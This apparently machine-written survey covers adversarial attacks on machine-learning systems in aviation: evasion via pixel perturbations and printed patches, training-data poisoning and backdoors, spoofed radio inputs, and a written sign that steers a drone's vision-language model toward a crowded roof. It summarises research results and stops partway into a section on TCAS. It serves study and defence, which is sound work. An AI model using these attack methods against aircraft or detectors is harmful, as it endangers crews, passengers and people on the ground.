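# Adversarial attacks on AI in aviation: false conclusions, disabled decision support and forced return to manual control

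## Machine learning in flight and air traffic control, and how people decide with it

An adversarial attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make it give a wrong answer or to stop it from giving a useful one. In aviation, most of the systems at risk advise people. For example, one detects other aircraft in camera images, and another estimates whether a landing jet will stop before the runway ends. A pilot, an air traffic controller or a military commander then decides what to do. An attacker doesn't need access to the aircraft's controls, because false information may be enough to cause a bad decision. If the system fails at a busy moment, or raises false alarms until the crew turn it off, people have to do by hand the tasks they had become used to doing with its help.

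Engineers write the rules of conventional avionics software and can trace each behaviour to a written requirement. In machine learning, they fit a model to many examples, and its behaviour results from the fitting. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety regulator, pointed out in a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that this makes the behaviour hard to describe fully. It also makes the system sensitive to the quality of its data, changes in its surroundings and cyber threats.

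### Advice and control

Decision support gives a pilot, controller or commander information, warnings or advice but leaves the decision to them, while automatic control moves the aircraft itself. Embraer offers a system of each kind on its E-Jet E2 airliners, according to Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Le système ROAAS d’Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe* (2026). The Runway Overrun Awareness and Alerting System (ROAAS) recalculates the stopping distance throughout the final approach from the aircraft's speed, weight, flap setting and braking capacity and the state of the runway. If the remaining runway looks too short, it alerts the crew, who can abandon the landing or brake differently. Embraer's takeoff system automatically raises the nose at takeoff and flies the first part of the climb.

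Whether a system advises pilots or acts for them can depend on the equipment. An airliner's collision avoidance system advises the crew to climb or descend, but on some Airbus aircraft the autopilot can follow the instruction while the pilots watch. Although the calculation is the same in both cases, the pilots' chance of catching a mistake in it differs.

EASA classifies AI by how much of the decision-making it takes over. Level 1, augmentation and assistance, covers systems that help a person gather information, analyse it or reach a decision. At Level 2, cooperation or collaboration, the system makes some decisions or takes some actions automatically while a person oversees it. At Level 3, advanced automation, a person has little or no real-time role; a June notice from EASA (2026) adds that the person may be at a remote site or not present at all. The September paper also lists a Level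 0 for software that collects and analyses information without a link to a decision.

Decision support mostly falls under Level 1, but it still carries risk. EASA warns that people may trust such systems too much or too little, and that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. An attacker can exploit both errors, because a crew that trusts a system too much will accept a false answer, and a crew that trusts it too little will switch it off while it still works.

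### What is in use in late 2026

Airlines already use software that estimates, from sensor records of engines and other components, which part will soon fail, so that a mechanic can inspect or replace it first. Some of these tools are trained models and others use older statistical methods. EASA still counts predictive maintenance among the applications that the industry is exploring, although airlines have bought such services for years. The software stays on the ground, and a mechanic can often check its output against the part itself. Such checks also matter for regulation, because in EASA's view a tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output.

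Militaries also use machine learning to recognize targets. The US Defense Department started Project Maven in 2017 to pick out objects of interest in drone video for human analysts. Little has been published on how accurately such models work in combat, so most of what researchers know about deceiving them comes from published image sets and trials outside combat.

The first approvals of AI on board civil aircraft are very recent. In October 2025 AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, wrote that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified for civil aviation. On 29 December ANAC, Brazil's regulator, announced that it had issued a special condition for AI in aircraft in connection with its approval of Embraer's ROAAS. A special condition is a set of requirements for technology that the existing rules do not cover. ROAAS uses multi-layer perceptrons, a simple kind of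 neural network that turns a list of numbers into an estimate. Embraer fixed their parameters after training. ANAC classes the system as Level 1 because it only gives warnings.

EASA approved ROAAS for the E-Jet E2 in July 2026. This is probably the neural-network version, but that has not been confirmed. ANAC did not name the aircraft, and a ROAAS also flies on a business jet, according to Aviation Business Journal's *Embraer’s Next‑Generation Praetor 600E Earns Triple Certification From ANAC, FAA, and EASA*. Le Journal de l'Aviation and de Vries (2026), in *EASA Certifies Embraer’s Runway Overrun Alert System for the E2 Jet Family*, both describe the European approval without mentioning neural networks. De Vries adds that Embraer has published no schedule for individual airlines. The evidence shows little more than that the system is certified and entering service.

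Camera-based traffic detection is undergoing certification. Daedalean, a Swiss company, has built a detector that looks for other aircraft in video, including those without a radio transponder, which the collision avoidance system cannot detect. AIN (2025) reported in June that the company was working with EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on two versions, PilotEye for aeroplanes and Ailumina Vista for helicopters. Both were designed to meet design assurance level C, the middle of aviation's five grades of rigour, which are based on how serious a failure would be. Regulators had by then finished two of four audits, and AIN gave the end of 2025 as the expected certification date.

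CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Guillaume Soudain, EASA's AI programme manager, said an AI traffic detector might be certified early in 2026. That date appears to have slipped. Searches of the aviation press up to early October 2026 found no announcement of such a certification, though the regulators' own approval lists could contain one that nobody publicised. The order of events fits Dubois's forecast, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, that runway overrun alerting would come before traffic detection.

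Daedalean's expertise in machine perception has both civil and military uses. Aerospace Testing International reports that Destinus, a defence company, has completed its purchase of the firm. The civil work continues, and Destinus also wants to use the expertise for navigation without satellites and for the seekers of interceptors and cruise missiles. A weakness found in one camera model may therefore interest people outside civil aviation, though it may not carry over to other systems.

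The remaining examples are research or demonstrations. Camera-based landing guidance finds the runway in an image and works out the aircraft's position relative to it. Daedalean has tested such a system in the cockpit of a small Eclipse jet, with the output on a tablet. FOR-DEC AI, from Kairós Aeroespacial, is a cockpit assistant that organises operational information, compares options and points out what is uncertain. Its name comes from a mnemonic that airline crews learn (facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution, check). AVweb reported in September 2026 that EASA had picked FOR-DEC AI as one of ten finalists from fifty entries for a competition at its AI conference, though this is not evidence of airworthiness. Kairós promises that the crew will be able to trace the software's reasoning and that "the pilot remains the decision-maker".

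In air traffic control, conflict resolution means finding a change of heading, height or speed that keeps two aircraft from coming too close. Learned systems would suggest such changes to the controller. EASA describes AI assistance to controllers as something the industry is exploring, so it is still in research. Learned components for collision avoidance on the aircraft are at a similar stage. ACAS X, the newer family of collision avoidance systems, looks up its advice in very large tables that engineers compute in advance, and a neural network can approximate such tables in far less memory. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) uses a system of this kind, PYCASX, as its test case. The framework helps engineers specify the operating conditions in which the network has to work, and for PYCASX it produced a more detailed specification than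 earlier ones for the same task.

### Why conventional warning systems matter here

TCAS, the collision avoidance system on today's airliners, contains no machine learning. It sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, uses the timing of the replies to calculate each aircraft's distance, and reads its altitude from their content. It uses this information to estimate the time until the aircraft are closest, and fixed rules determine when to show a traffic warning and when to issue a resolution advisory, the instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. Terrain warning systems are conventional too. They compare the aircraft's position, which comes largely from satellite navigation, with a stored map of terrain and obstacles. Even ACAS X, in its standard form, uses a fixed table that engineers derived from a mathematical model of encounters, and it does not learn from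 flights.

Much of the best evidence on attacks in aviation concerns rule-based systems such as TCAS, and it carries over to learned systems in two respects. A trained model that takes its traffic picture from transponder replies is as exposed to false replies as TCAS is, because the false data enters before any model runs. Pilots also respond to what they see and hear in the cockpit, so a crew that has had five false terrain warnings in an hour will think about the sixth in much the same way whether a rule or a neural network produced it.

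The analogy with deceiving TCAS does not extend to whether a few painted shapes can hide an aeroplane from a camera model, because TCAS has no comparable weakness. Only experiments on trained models can test that.

### The decision loop in an ordinary encounter

John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, described decision-making as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. People repeat this cycle, usually called the OODA loop, as the situation changes. Boyd had combat in mind, where the side that completes the cycle faster can leave its opponent reacting to a situation that no longer exists, but the cycle describes a routine airline encounter just as well.

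Suppose an airliner is descending and another aircraft is climbing towards it from below. The crew observe a symbol on the traffic display, hear the controller mention the other flight, and perhaps see it through the window. They then orient themselves by working out what this information means. The controller has probably told the other aircraft to stop its climb a thousand feet below them, and in their experience such encounters usually end there. But the display shows the other aircraft still climbing fast, and TCAS then issues a resolution advisory to climb. The pilots decide to follow it. They act when one disconnects the autopilot and raises the nose while the other tells the controller. The new flight path changes what everyone sees, so the crew repeat the loop until TCAS announces that the conflict is over.

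Orientation matters most in Boyd's account, because it governs both what people look for and what they conclude. A crew who expect the other aircraft to level off will read an ambiguous symbol as a sign that it is doing so. Decision support can enter at any point before the action. A traffic detector adds to what the crew observe, an assistant such as FOR-DEC AI would help them orient, and a resolution advisory comes close to making the decision for them. The designers of TCAS assumed that a pilot would begin to respond to a first advisory within about five seconds, and crews must follow it even when it conflicts with the controller's instructions. This deliberately leaves them little time to seek a second opinion.

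### How an attacker can interfere

Certification already covers how software behaves when things go wrong. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* lists equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data among the conditions that engineers have to examine. For trained models, it adds rare weather and incomplete information. These are mostly accidents, and engineers can estimate how often they happen, but an attacker deliberately searches for an input that makes the system fail, however rare that input would be by chance.

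An evasion attack targets a model in use through its inputs. Let f be the model, with parameters θ, and let x be an input, such as a camera image, with correct label y. The attacker looks for a change δ, among those they are able to make, such that f(x + δ; θ) ≠ y. The altered input x + δ is called an adversarial example. Laboratory studies often allow any change that stays below a small limit ε at each pixel, so that a person would not notice it. At an airport, attackers are limited to what they can print, paint or project, and the attack must keep working as the aircraft moves and the light changes.

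Poisoning happens earlier, during training. Training chooses the θ that gives the smallest average error over a collection of examples D, so an attacker who alters part of D can change the resulting θ. The attacker may want to make the model worse in general, or to plant a backdoor so that the model performs normally in every test and fails only when a particular mark or pattern appears. Freezing a network, as Embraer did with ROAAS, prevents anyone from poisoning it through the data it receives in flight, but does not protect it from bad examples in its training data.

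Denial makes a system unavailable, or so unreliable that its users stop using it. It can work without anyone believing a false output. An attacker can cut off an input, overload the system or provoke false alarms until the crew lose patience. The resulting change from an automated or aided mode to a simpler or manual one is called reversion. Provoking reversion is attractive to attackers partly because it is often the correct response to a failure.

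The difficulty of these attacks, especially evasion, depends partly on how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate which small change to the input increases the error fastest. A black-box attacker lacks them and has to either try inputs and watch the outputs, or train a substitute model, since inputs that deceive the substitute often deceive the original too. White-box results therefore tend to show the worst case, while black-box results are usually closer to what an outsider could achieve. Avionics vendors keep their models private, but a frozen model is the same in every unit that carries it, so someone who extracts it from one unit has white-box access to all the others.

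Radio attacks include jamming, which drowns out a signal, and spoofing, which replaces it with a false one. A spoofed transponder reply can report an aircraft that isn't there without exploiting any flaw in a trained model. If a model processes the reply, its output may be correct for the false data it received. Making the model more robust to small disturbances would not help, but checking the report against another sensor might.

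*A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (Ghazanfari, Sharifi and colleagues, 2026) catalogues threats to electric air taxis by subsystem, drawing heavily on what is known about ordinary airliners and drones. Most of these threats reach the aircraft by one of four routes. The last column of the table follows from how each route works.

| Route | What the attacker changes | Systems within reach | Access required |
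|---|---|---|---|
| The visible scene | Patterns, objects or lighting in front of a camera | Runway and traffic detection; target recognition | A place in the camera's view, such as the ground near a runway or the surface of another aircraft; no contact with the aircraft under attack |
| Radio signals | Satellite navigation signals, transponder replies, broadcast position reports, voice or data messages | Navigation, TCAS and ACAS X, terrain warning, controllers' traffic displays | A transmitter within range of the receiver; no login and no physical contact |
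| Data loaded on the ground | Navigation and terrain databases, flight plans, performance software on pilots' tablets | Flight management, terrain warning, takeoff and landing calculations | A way into a supplier, an airline network, a tablet or a maintenance computer, or an insider's help |
| The training process | Training examples, labels, ready-made models or the tools that build the final software | Any learned component | A way into the developer or one of its data suppliers, before the model is frozen |

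An attacker can use the first two routes in the table without anything from inside the industry, but has to be in the right place while the aircraft is there. Attacks through ground data or training require a break-in or a collaborator, but the attacker can be far away when the effect appears, and one success may affect a whole fleet. Attackers can also combine routes. A backdoor planted during training stays dormant until its trigger appears in the visible scene, perhaps years later, and whoever puts the trigger there needs no access to the model.

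## Making image recognition see the wrong thing

A model receives a camera image as a long list of pixel values. An attacker can change the model's output a great deal by shifting each value slightly in whichever direction favours a wrong answer, while the picture looks the same to a person. A short calculation explains why this works, why random noise does much less harm, and why a printed patch can work without changing the rest of the picture.

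### How small changes add up

The simplest kind of detector multiplies each pixel value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds up the results to get a score w·x, and reports a runway if the score is above a threshold. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most ε raises the score the most by adding ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracting ε wherever it is negative. This change, δ = ε·sign(w), raises the score by w·δ = ε·Σ|wᵢ|.

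If an image has 10,000 pixels with values between 0 and 1, and the mean |w| and ε are both 0.01, the sum of |w| is 100 and the score shifts by 1.0. Each pixel changes by less than three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image. If the score was 0.6 below the threshold, the detector now reports a runway that isn't there. Reversing the sign of every pixel change would hide a real runway whose score was 0.6 above the threshold.

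Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. If the weights are of similar size, its typical effect on the score, ε·√(Σwᵢ²), is about 0.01, a hundredth of the attacker's effect. The attacker's effect is larger by a factor equal to the square root of the number of pixels, so the gap grows with the size of the image. A detector can therefore pass every test with noisy images and still fail against someone who knows its weights.

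Deep networks respond almost linearly to very small changes in their input, although they are not linear overall: f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ. The gradient ∇f(x) takes the place of w and lists how fast the output changes with each pixel. During training, engineers compute gradients to adjust the network's parameters. A white-box attacker keeps the parameters fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels instead. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in 2014, takes one such step, δ = ε·sign(∇ₓL), where L is the error that training is meant to reduce. Later methods repeat the step many times, change as few pixels as possible, or look for a single change that works on almost any image. *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022) reviews several of these methods.

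A patch also shifts the score, but it changes a few pixels a lot instead of changing all of them slightly. In the example above, a patch covering 2% of the image turns 200 pixels from mid-grey to black or white, which shifts the score by 200 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 1.0, the same amount as before. An attacker can print the patch, although anyone can see it.

Many models in vehicles, including those in landing systems, estimate a number instead of answering yes or no, and an attacker tries to push that estimate as far as possible. *UniAda* (2026), a study of attacks on self-driving software, shows an example in which an imperceptible change moved a network's predicted steering angle from 0.1° to 21°.

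### From a runway image to an aircraft's position

*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage camera-based landing system, using a design from Daedalean. A learned detector first draws a box around the runway. The system crops the image to that box, and a second stage finds the runway's corners and edge lines. The last stage can use ordinary geometry to calculate the camera's position, since the real positions of the corners are known and only one camera position fits the image. The result then goes to a controller or a pilot's display.

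Even a correct geometric calculation can pass on an error from the stages before it. The LARD 2.0 images are 1,024 pixels wide, and the dataset's sample scenario has a field of view of 60°, so an object W metres wide at a distance of d metres appears about 887·W/d pixels wide. At 6,000 metres, where the approach begins, a runway 45 metres wide spans fewer than seven pixels. If an attack makes it look one pixel wider, an estimate from width alone puts the aircraft at about 5,200 metres. With a correct height from the altimeter, the aircraft would then seem to be 40 metres above a three-degree glide path, and the guidance would command a steeper descent. At 280 metres, the same one-pixel error changes the estimated distance by only about two metres.

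Real estimators use all four corners and can do better than this. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) reports corner estimates with sub-pixel precision and a monitor that rejects faulty ones. But the example shows why small errors matter most far from the runway, where a crew would also find them hardest to notice by looking out the window.

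Errors in the first stage can be larger. If the box misses the runway, the second stage doesn't receive the runway's corners, and the system either gives no position or calculates one from the wrong features. Airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic, according to Bougacha and colleagues. At such an airport, the detector could put its box around the parallel runway. That error might be harder to catch than a missing box, because the corners would be real and the calculated position would be consistent with them.

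How much an error matters also depends on what the aircraft does next, so two 2023 papers tested camera software together with a simulated aircraft. *Refining Perception Contracts* ran the actual position-estimating code against a detailed model of the aircraft's motion. In *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System*, Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues connected a runway estimator to a controller for a simulated Beechcraft Baron and used software to search for landings that broke their specifications. Neither paper was about an attacker, but an attacker would have to defeat the same feedback loop between the camera software and the aircraft's controller.

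Drones that choose their own emergency landing site may be open to a cruder attack that uses a written sign. *CHAI* (2025) considers a drone that photographs the rooftops below and uses a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, to pick the safest. The attacker puts a sign on a crowded roof, worded to make the model choose that roof. The attack depends on the model's ability to read, which a plain runway detector lacks.

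### An attack on runway detection, and a partial recovery

Li, Angelov and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test on landing images in *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection*. They used the first version of the LARD dataset, which consists mostly of synthetic approach images from Google Earth. In federated learning, several organisations train one model together by exchanging parameter updates without sharing their images. Li and colleagues simulated five such organisations with 2,800 training images each. The model was a large vision transformer first trained to find lanes on roads, on the assumption that runways look similar.

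They tested on 2,221 synthetic images from 40 airports and 103 real pictures from landing footage. They attacked every image with seven methods, including the fast gradient sign method and several of its iterative successors. All seven alter pixel values directly, so a real attacker would need access to the image after the camera takes it. The error in the table is an average over six estimated quantities: distance along the approach, two path angles, and the aircraft's yaw, pitch and roll.

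| Model and test images | Error, synthetic images | Error, real images |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended model, attacked images | 52.5% | 59.1% |
| Federated training only, attacked images | 44.2% | 50.7% |
| Attacked examples added to training, attacked images | 31.6% | 38.3% |
| Full system, attacked images | 21.4% | 29.0% |
| Full system, clean images | 19.5% | 26.3% |

The full defence cut the error under attack by about 30 percentage points on both synthetic and real images. Most of this reduction came from a form of adversarial training that uses attacked examples alongside clean ones. The attacks' remaining effect was small, at 1.9 points on synthetic images and 2.7 on real ones.

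Li and colleagues do not report the undefended model's error on clean images, so it is harder to tell how much the attacks increased it. Eight other models they trained on the same data had errors of 23% to 30% on clean synthetic images. If the undefended model performed about as well, the attacks roughly doubled its error.

The recovery may also be smaller in service. The same algorithms produced the attacked images for training and for testing, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would handle attacks it was not trained on. An average error of 26% on real, unattacked pictures is far too large for landing an aircraft. The study shows that a defence can close most of the gap between clean and attacked performance in a research model, but nobody has shown the same for a model accurate enough to certify.

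### Steering an aircraft off the taxiway

A wrong answer on one image may not matter if the next image corrects it. The best evidence on this comes from taxiing. TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing neural network, estimates an aircraft's position on the runway from a camera on the right wing, and a simple controller uses the estimate to steer. Boeing's main requirement, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), was that the aircraft should always stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

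Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, trained their own small network for the same task and attacked it in a flight simulator. A Cessna Caravan taxied at 5 metres per second and took one picture each second, which the software shrank to 128 grey pixels. In 400 runs without interference, each from a random starting position, the aircraft was never much more than a metre off the centreline after 20 seconds.

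The attack used a verification tool to calculate which change to each image, within a limit ε per pixel, would alter the steering most in a given direction. A search program then tried sequences of these changes over a whole run, looking for one that moved the aircraft more than ten metres from the centreline. It found none with ε at 0.027 of the brightness range, but at 0.028 it found one that took 26 seconds, and at 0.04 one that took 11. The threshold is sharp because the controller keeps steering back, and the attack succeeds only if its effect on the steering is larger than these corrections.

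At an intermediate limit of 0.035, constantly pushing the aircraft left was not enough. The search found a sequence that first turned it right, then swung it hard left across the centreline and off the taxiway. When Julian and colleagues replaced the calculated changes with the most harmful of 5,000 random ones for each image, at the same limit, the aircraft never strayed more than five metres. The difference between aligned and random changes, shown in the arithmetic above, therefore also appears in a moving system.

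They also found that the attack worked by darkening the taxiway's edge lines in the images, and that the network was easiest to mislead while the aircraft crossed the centreline in the gap between two dashes. When the aircraft crossed at a painted dash, it stayed on the taxiway. They altered the shrunken image inside the computer, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could do the same with paint.

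Taxiing networks also fail without an attacker. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) found starting positions from which an ordinary runway marking caused TaxiNet to steer the aircraft off the runway. The aircraft taxied correctly when the researchers covered the marking in the image. In the Boeing study, however, a simulated tyre mark had so little effect that the team dropped it from the tests. The two studies used different markings and perhaps different versions of the network, but their results suggest that testing is needed to find out which features of a scene matter.

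Random noise can also cause failures if the standard is strict enough. *SAVER* (2024) tested whether an aircraft guided by TaxiNet, starting five metres off the centreline and with random noise added to every pixel, would be within one metre of the centreline after taxiing 100 metres. The likelihood of success fell short of 90%. Julian and colleagues counted only a ten-metre deviation as failure, so the two findings do not conflict.

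In other systems, the software that processes the model's output keeps the error from affecting the outcome. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) describes patches placed on simulated roads to make cars steer into the opposite lane. The patches changed the model's predicted direction, but the car's controller and its hand-written rules kept the car from following it. An attack on an aircraft's camera model could fail for the same reason, and testing the model alone would not reveal that.

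### Cameras that look for other aircraft

Traffic detectors are closer to certification than taxiing networks, so attacks on them would be of more practical interest. Ghazanfari and colleagues say the threats to air taxi cameras include patches that hide aircraft. There seems to be no published experiment on attacking an airborne traffic detector, but a single literature search could have missed one, and manufacturers may have run such tests privately.

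*AVOIDDS* (Smyers, Katz and colleagues, 2023) provides tools that could be used to test how attacks on image recognition affect collision avoidance. It includes 72,000 simulated images of other aircraft, trained detectors and a simulator that runs whole encounters. When the detector finds an aircraft in an image, the simulator passes that aircraft's position to avoidance logic loosely modelled on ACAS X. If the detector misses the aircraft, the logic gives no advice. The simulator counts near mid-air collisions, in which the two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Smyers and colleagues varied the weather, time of day, region and aircraft type, but did not test any attacks.

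Distance would be a serious obstacle for a patch here. At one kilometre, a patch two metres across covers fewer than two pixels in the landing camera from the earlier example, too few to hold a pattern. A traffic camera may have a much finer resolution, but the patch would still have to work early enough to prevent a useful warning. The attacker would also need control of the other aircraft's paintwork, and someone with that much control would find it simpler to switch off the transponder and fly at the victim.

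### Hiding parked aircraft from above

Parked aircraft are better subjects for a patch because they are large and stationary. The Dutch research organisation TNO and its partners tested the idea in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander et al., 2020). They considered drone surveillance in which a detector searches the footage and passes its detections to a human operator for confirmation. The operator can reject a false alarm but never gets to review an aircraft that the detector misses, so the OODA loop fails at its first stage, observation.

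Adhikari and colleagues attacked YOLOv2, a widely used object detector, which had already been trained on aerial and satellite photographs. They pasted a patch onto the aircraft in 2,200 images and repeatedly adjusted the patch's colours to lower the detector's confidence, which took about 30 hours on one graphics card. They rotated the patch at random, since aircraft park in any direction, and ended up with mostly circular patterns. They then tested the patch on 850 other images.

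Covering part of an aeroplane with anything makes it harder to recognise, so the researchers compared each patch with a patch of random noise in the same place. The table gives average precision, a score that reflects both missed aircraft and false alarms. A perfect detector scores 100%.

| Patch | Width as a share of the aircraft's outline box | With random noise | With the adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|
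| Large, on the aircraft | 20% | 52.3% | 5.6% |
| Small, on the aircraft | 10% | 94.0% | 37.8% |
| Large, beside the aircraft | 20% | 99.0% | 83.3% |

Of the two patches on the aircraft, the small one shows the effect of the pattern more clearly. It covers only 1% of the box around the aircraft, and noise in the same place did almost nothing, so nearly all of the drop in detection comes from the pattern. About half of the large patch's effect comes from its size. But the large patch hid every aircraft when the detector was set so that one report in five was a false alarm.

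All of these attacks were carried out on digital images. Adhikari and colleagues expected a printed patch on an aeroplane to have a similar effect, but nobody tested this, and there is reason to doubt it. *ALLUDE* (2026), a system for testing attacks in simulated scenes, was built partly because patches pasted onto finished images don't respond properly to the scene's lighting and can shift from frame to frame. Its developers argue that this inconsistent placement makes attacks look stronger, and defences weaker, than they are.

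The patches are also conspicuous. *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022) trained a second detector to look for ten known patches in satellite pictures of aircraft, and it found them almost without error, with an F1 score of 0.999 out of 1. A defender could run it alongside the first detector, and a patch would then draw attention to the aircraft it was supposed to hide. But the second detector was trained on those same ten patches, so it might miss a new one. In *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets*, Wise and Plested (2022) tried to make patches harder to spot by limiting how noticeable the colours could be. This probably makes them less effective, since Adhikari and colleagues' small patch lost much of its effect when they made it less colourful.

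### Tyres on Russian bombers

A satellite photograph of 28 August 2023 shows a Tu-95 bomber at Russia's Engels air base with car tyres on its wings and fuselage. This is the best-known case outside the laboratory, though it may not be an attack on a learned model. About a year later Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in a discussion of AI that with tyres on the wings, many computer vision models have trouble "identifying that that's a plane" (The Defense Post, 2024). Business Insider reports that she said this at an event of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

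The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treats this as confirmation of the tyres' purpose. An image-matching seeker compares the missile's camera image with a stored picture of the target, and it may use conventional software instead of a trained network. Moore's quoted words describe what tyres do to vision models in general and are not evidence of what Russian commanders intended. SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?* points out that Russia has never explained the tyres.

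Some observers instead thought the tyres were shields, according to Business Insider, and The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack* suggested that they might break up the aircraft's infrared signature. The same article called the tyres' effectiveness unknown, and no public account shows a weapon missing a bomber because of them. If the tyres do confuse image matching, they do it by making an aeroplane look unlike the picture it is matched against, without any calculation of gradients.

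### Distance, angle, weather and the unknown model

An adversarial pattern computed on a desktop may not fool a real camera at a real distance, especially if the attacker doesn't know what model is behind the camera. RAND, an American research institute, examined this problem for the US Defense Department in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues. In their scenario, one side uses AI to search for a valuable object from the air while the other tries to hide it. They concluded that such attacks pose less risk than academic research implies.

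Their own data give little support to the part of the objection about unknown models. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small everyday pictures, and varied how much the attacker knew about it. An attacker who knew all the parameters cut the classifier's accuracy from 73% to 8%. One who had neither the training data nor the right network design, and had to build a substitute model, still cut it to 18%. Blurring the substitute's training images, to imitate a different camera, made the attack two percentage points less effective.

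In a field test, Zhang and colleagues filmed a Jeep from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet, with and without printed patches. They gave the attacker full knowledge of all three detectors. The patches reduced detection almost to zero in digital tests, but on the real Jeep they had some effect at low height, and at about 100 feet they made the detectors report two objects instead of one. Higher up, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern and the effect disappeared. The researchers reason that from operational distances a patch would have to be as large as a football field.

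Another argument in the report is that even if a patch worked in 99% of video frames, the detector would still find the vehicle every 3.3 seconds, which is often enough to follow it. This assumes that the patch's success in one frame doesn't affect its chances in the next. In practice, neighbouring frames show nearly the same view, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next, and its failures may come in clusters with long gaps between them. The argument is stronger for a drone that circles its target than for one that passes over it once.

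Two experiments from 2026 suggest different conclusions. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) printed patches for a car and photographed it from heights of about 40 and 60 metres, somewhat above the height at which RAND's patches stopped working. In digital tests, strips laid around the car worked best, reducing the detector's confidence by up to 86%. Outdoors, a poster-sized patch on the roof worked better because it stayed visible, and confidence fell to between 20% and 34% of its normal level. A confidence of 0.9 would drop to between 0.18 and 0.31, which would hide the car from a detector with a threshold of 0.4, as in the TNO study, but not from one with a threshold of 0.15. Like RAND, Woo and Lee gave the attacker full knowledge of the model.

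Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, designed their patch around physical limits. They measured which colours their printer could produce, kept the decal small enough for a vehicle's roof, and removed detail too fine for the camera. They also subtracted the effect of a control patch of the same size. The remaining effect was small even in simulation. It was at most 2.6 percentage points against four object detectors, and reached 12 points against one model that labels every pixel of an image. The printed decals had no detectable effect, but the test could only rule out success rates above 13.3%, so it could not rule out the 12.1% predicted by the simulation.

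These results disagree less than they seem to, because a patch's effect depends on how many pixels it fills, which depends on more than distance. The decals in Shrestha and colleagues' work were two metres wide, and each pixel covered 5.6 centimetres of ground, so a decal was about 36 pixels across. A telephoto lens at a great height can produce the same picture as a drone close by. This weakens RAND's comparison with a football field, which scales the patch up with distance as if the camera stayed the same. An image detailed enough to identify an aeroplane by its shape will also show a patch a fifth as wide as the aeroplane is long (three metres for a 15-metre fighter), though perhaps not the finer parts of the pattern.

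Viewing angle is a stronger objection, because the defender chooses where to look from and a flat patch on a wing looks like a thin strip from the side. TNO's patches allowed for rotation in overhead pictures, which is the easy case. There is less evidence on weather. Woo and Lee simulated fog and changes in light while designing their patches, to make them more robust, but found that this did not reliably help and sometimes made the patches worse. An earlier field study by Du and colleagues put patches on and near cars and took atmospheric conditions into account, and Shrestha and colleagues report that it found an effect outdoors.

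Not knowing the defender's model also seems to hinder an attacker more with aerial pictures than it did in RAND's test with small everyday images. Shrestha and colleagues designed their decals with full access to two models and also tried them on others, and the results varied considerably between models. An attacker who can't test a patch on the defender's detector would have to rely on luck, or design the patch against many detectors at once and accept a weaker effect on each.

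RAND makes an exception for large targets that seldom move, and a parked bomber is one. None of the field tests described here put a patch on an aircraft. For most other purposes, Zhang and colleagues think cheaper and simpler tricks often work better, though these can fail too. In a simulation with radar images, they placed a small metal reflector, which shows up as a bright spot, on each vehicle. The detector's average precision fell from 57% to 32%, but returned to 56% after they retrained it on images with reflectors.

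## False traffic and wrong manoeuvre advice

Airliners' collision avoidance systems find other traffic by radio, so an attacker has to send false replies that describe an aircraft on a collision course. A painted pattern cannot deceive them. False replies work on TCAS and the standard form of ACAS X, which contain no trained model, and would work on learned systems that use the same replies. Learned systems can also give wrong advice even when their data is correct.

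### From a radio reply to an instruction

TCAS calculates the distance to another aircraft from the delay t between its radio query and the transponder's reply, using r = c·t/2, where c is the speed of light and t excludes the transponder's processing time. For an aircraft five nautical miles away, t is about 62 microseconds. TCAS estimates direction from differences in the strength and phase of the incoming signal, which is harder and less accurate than measuring distance (Katz, Moss and colleagues, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2025). It repeats the query every five seconds, or every second when the threat is greater, and combines the replies into a track, an estimate of the other aircraft's position and motion.

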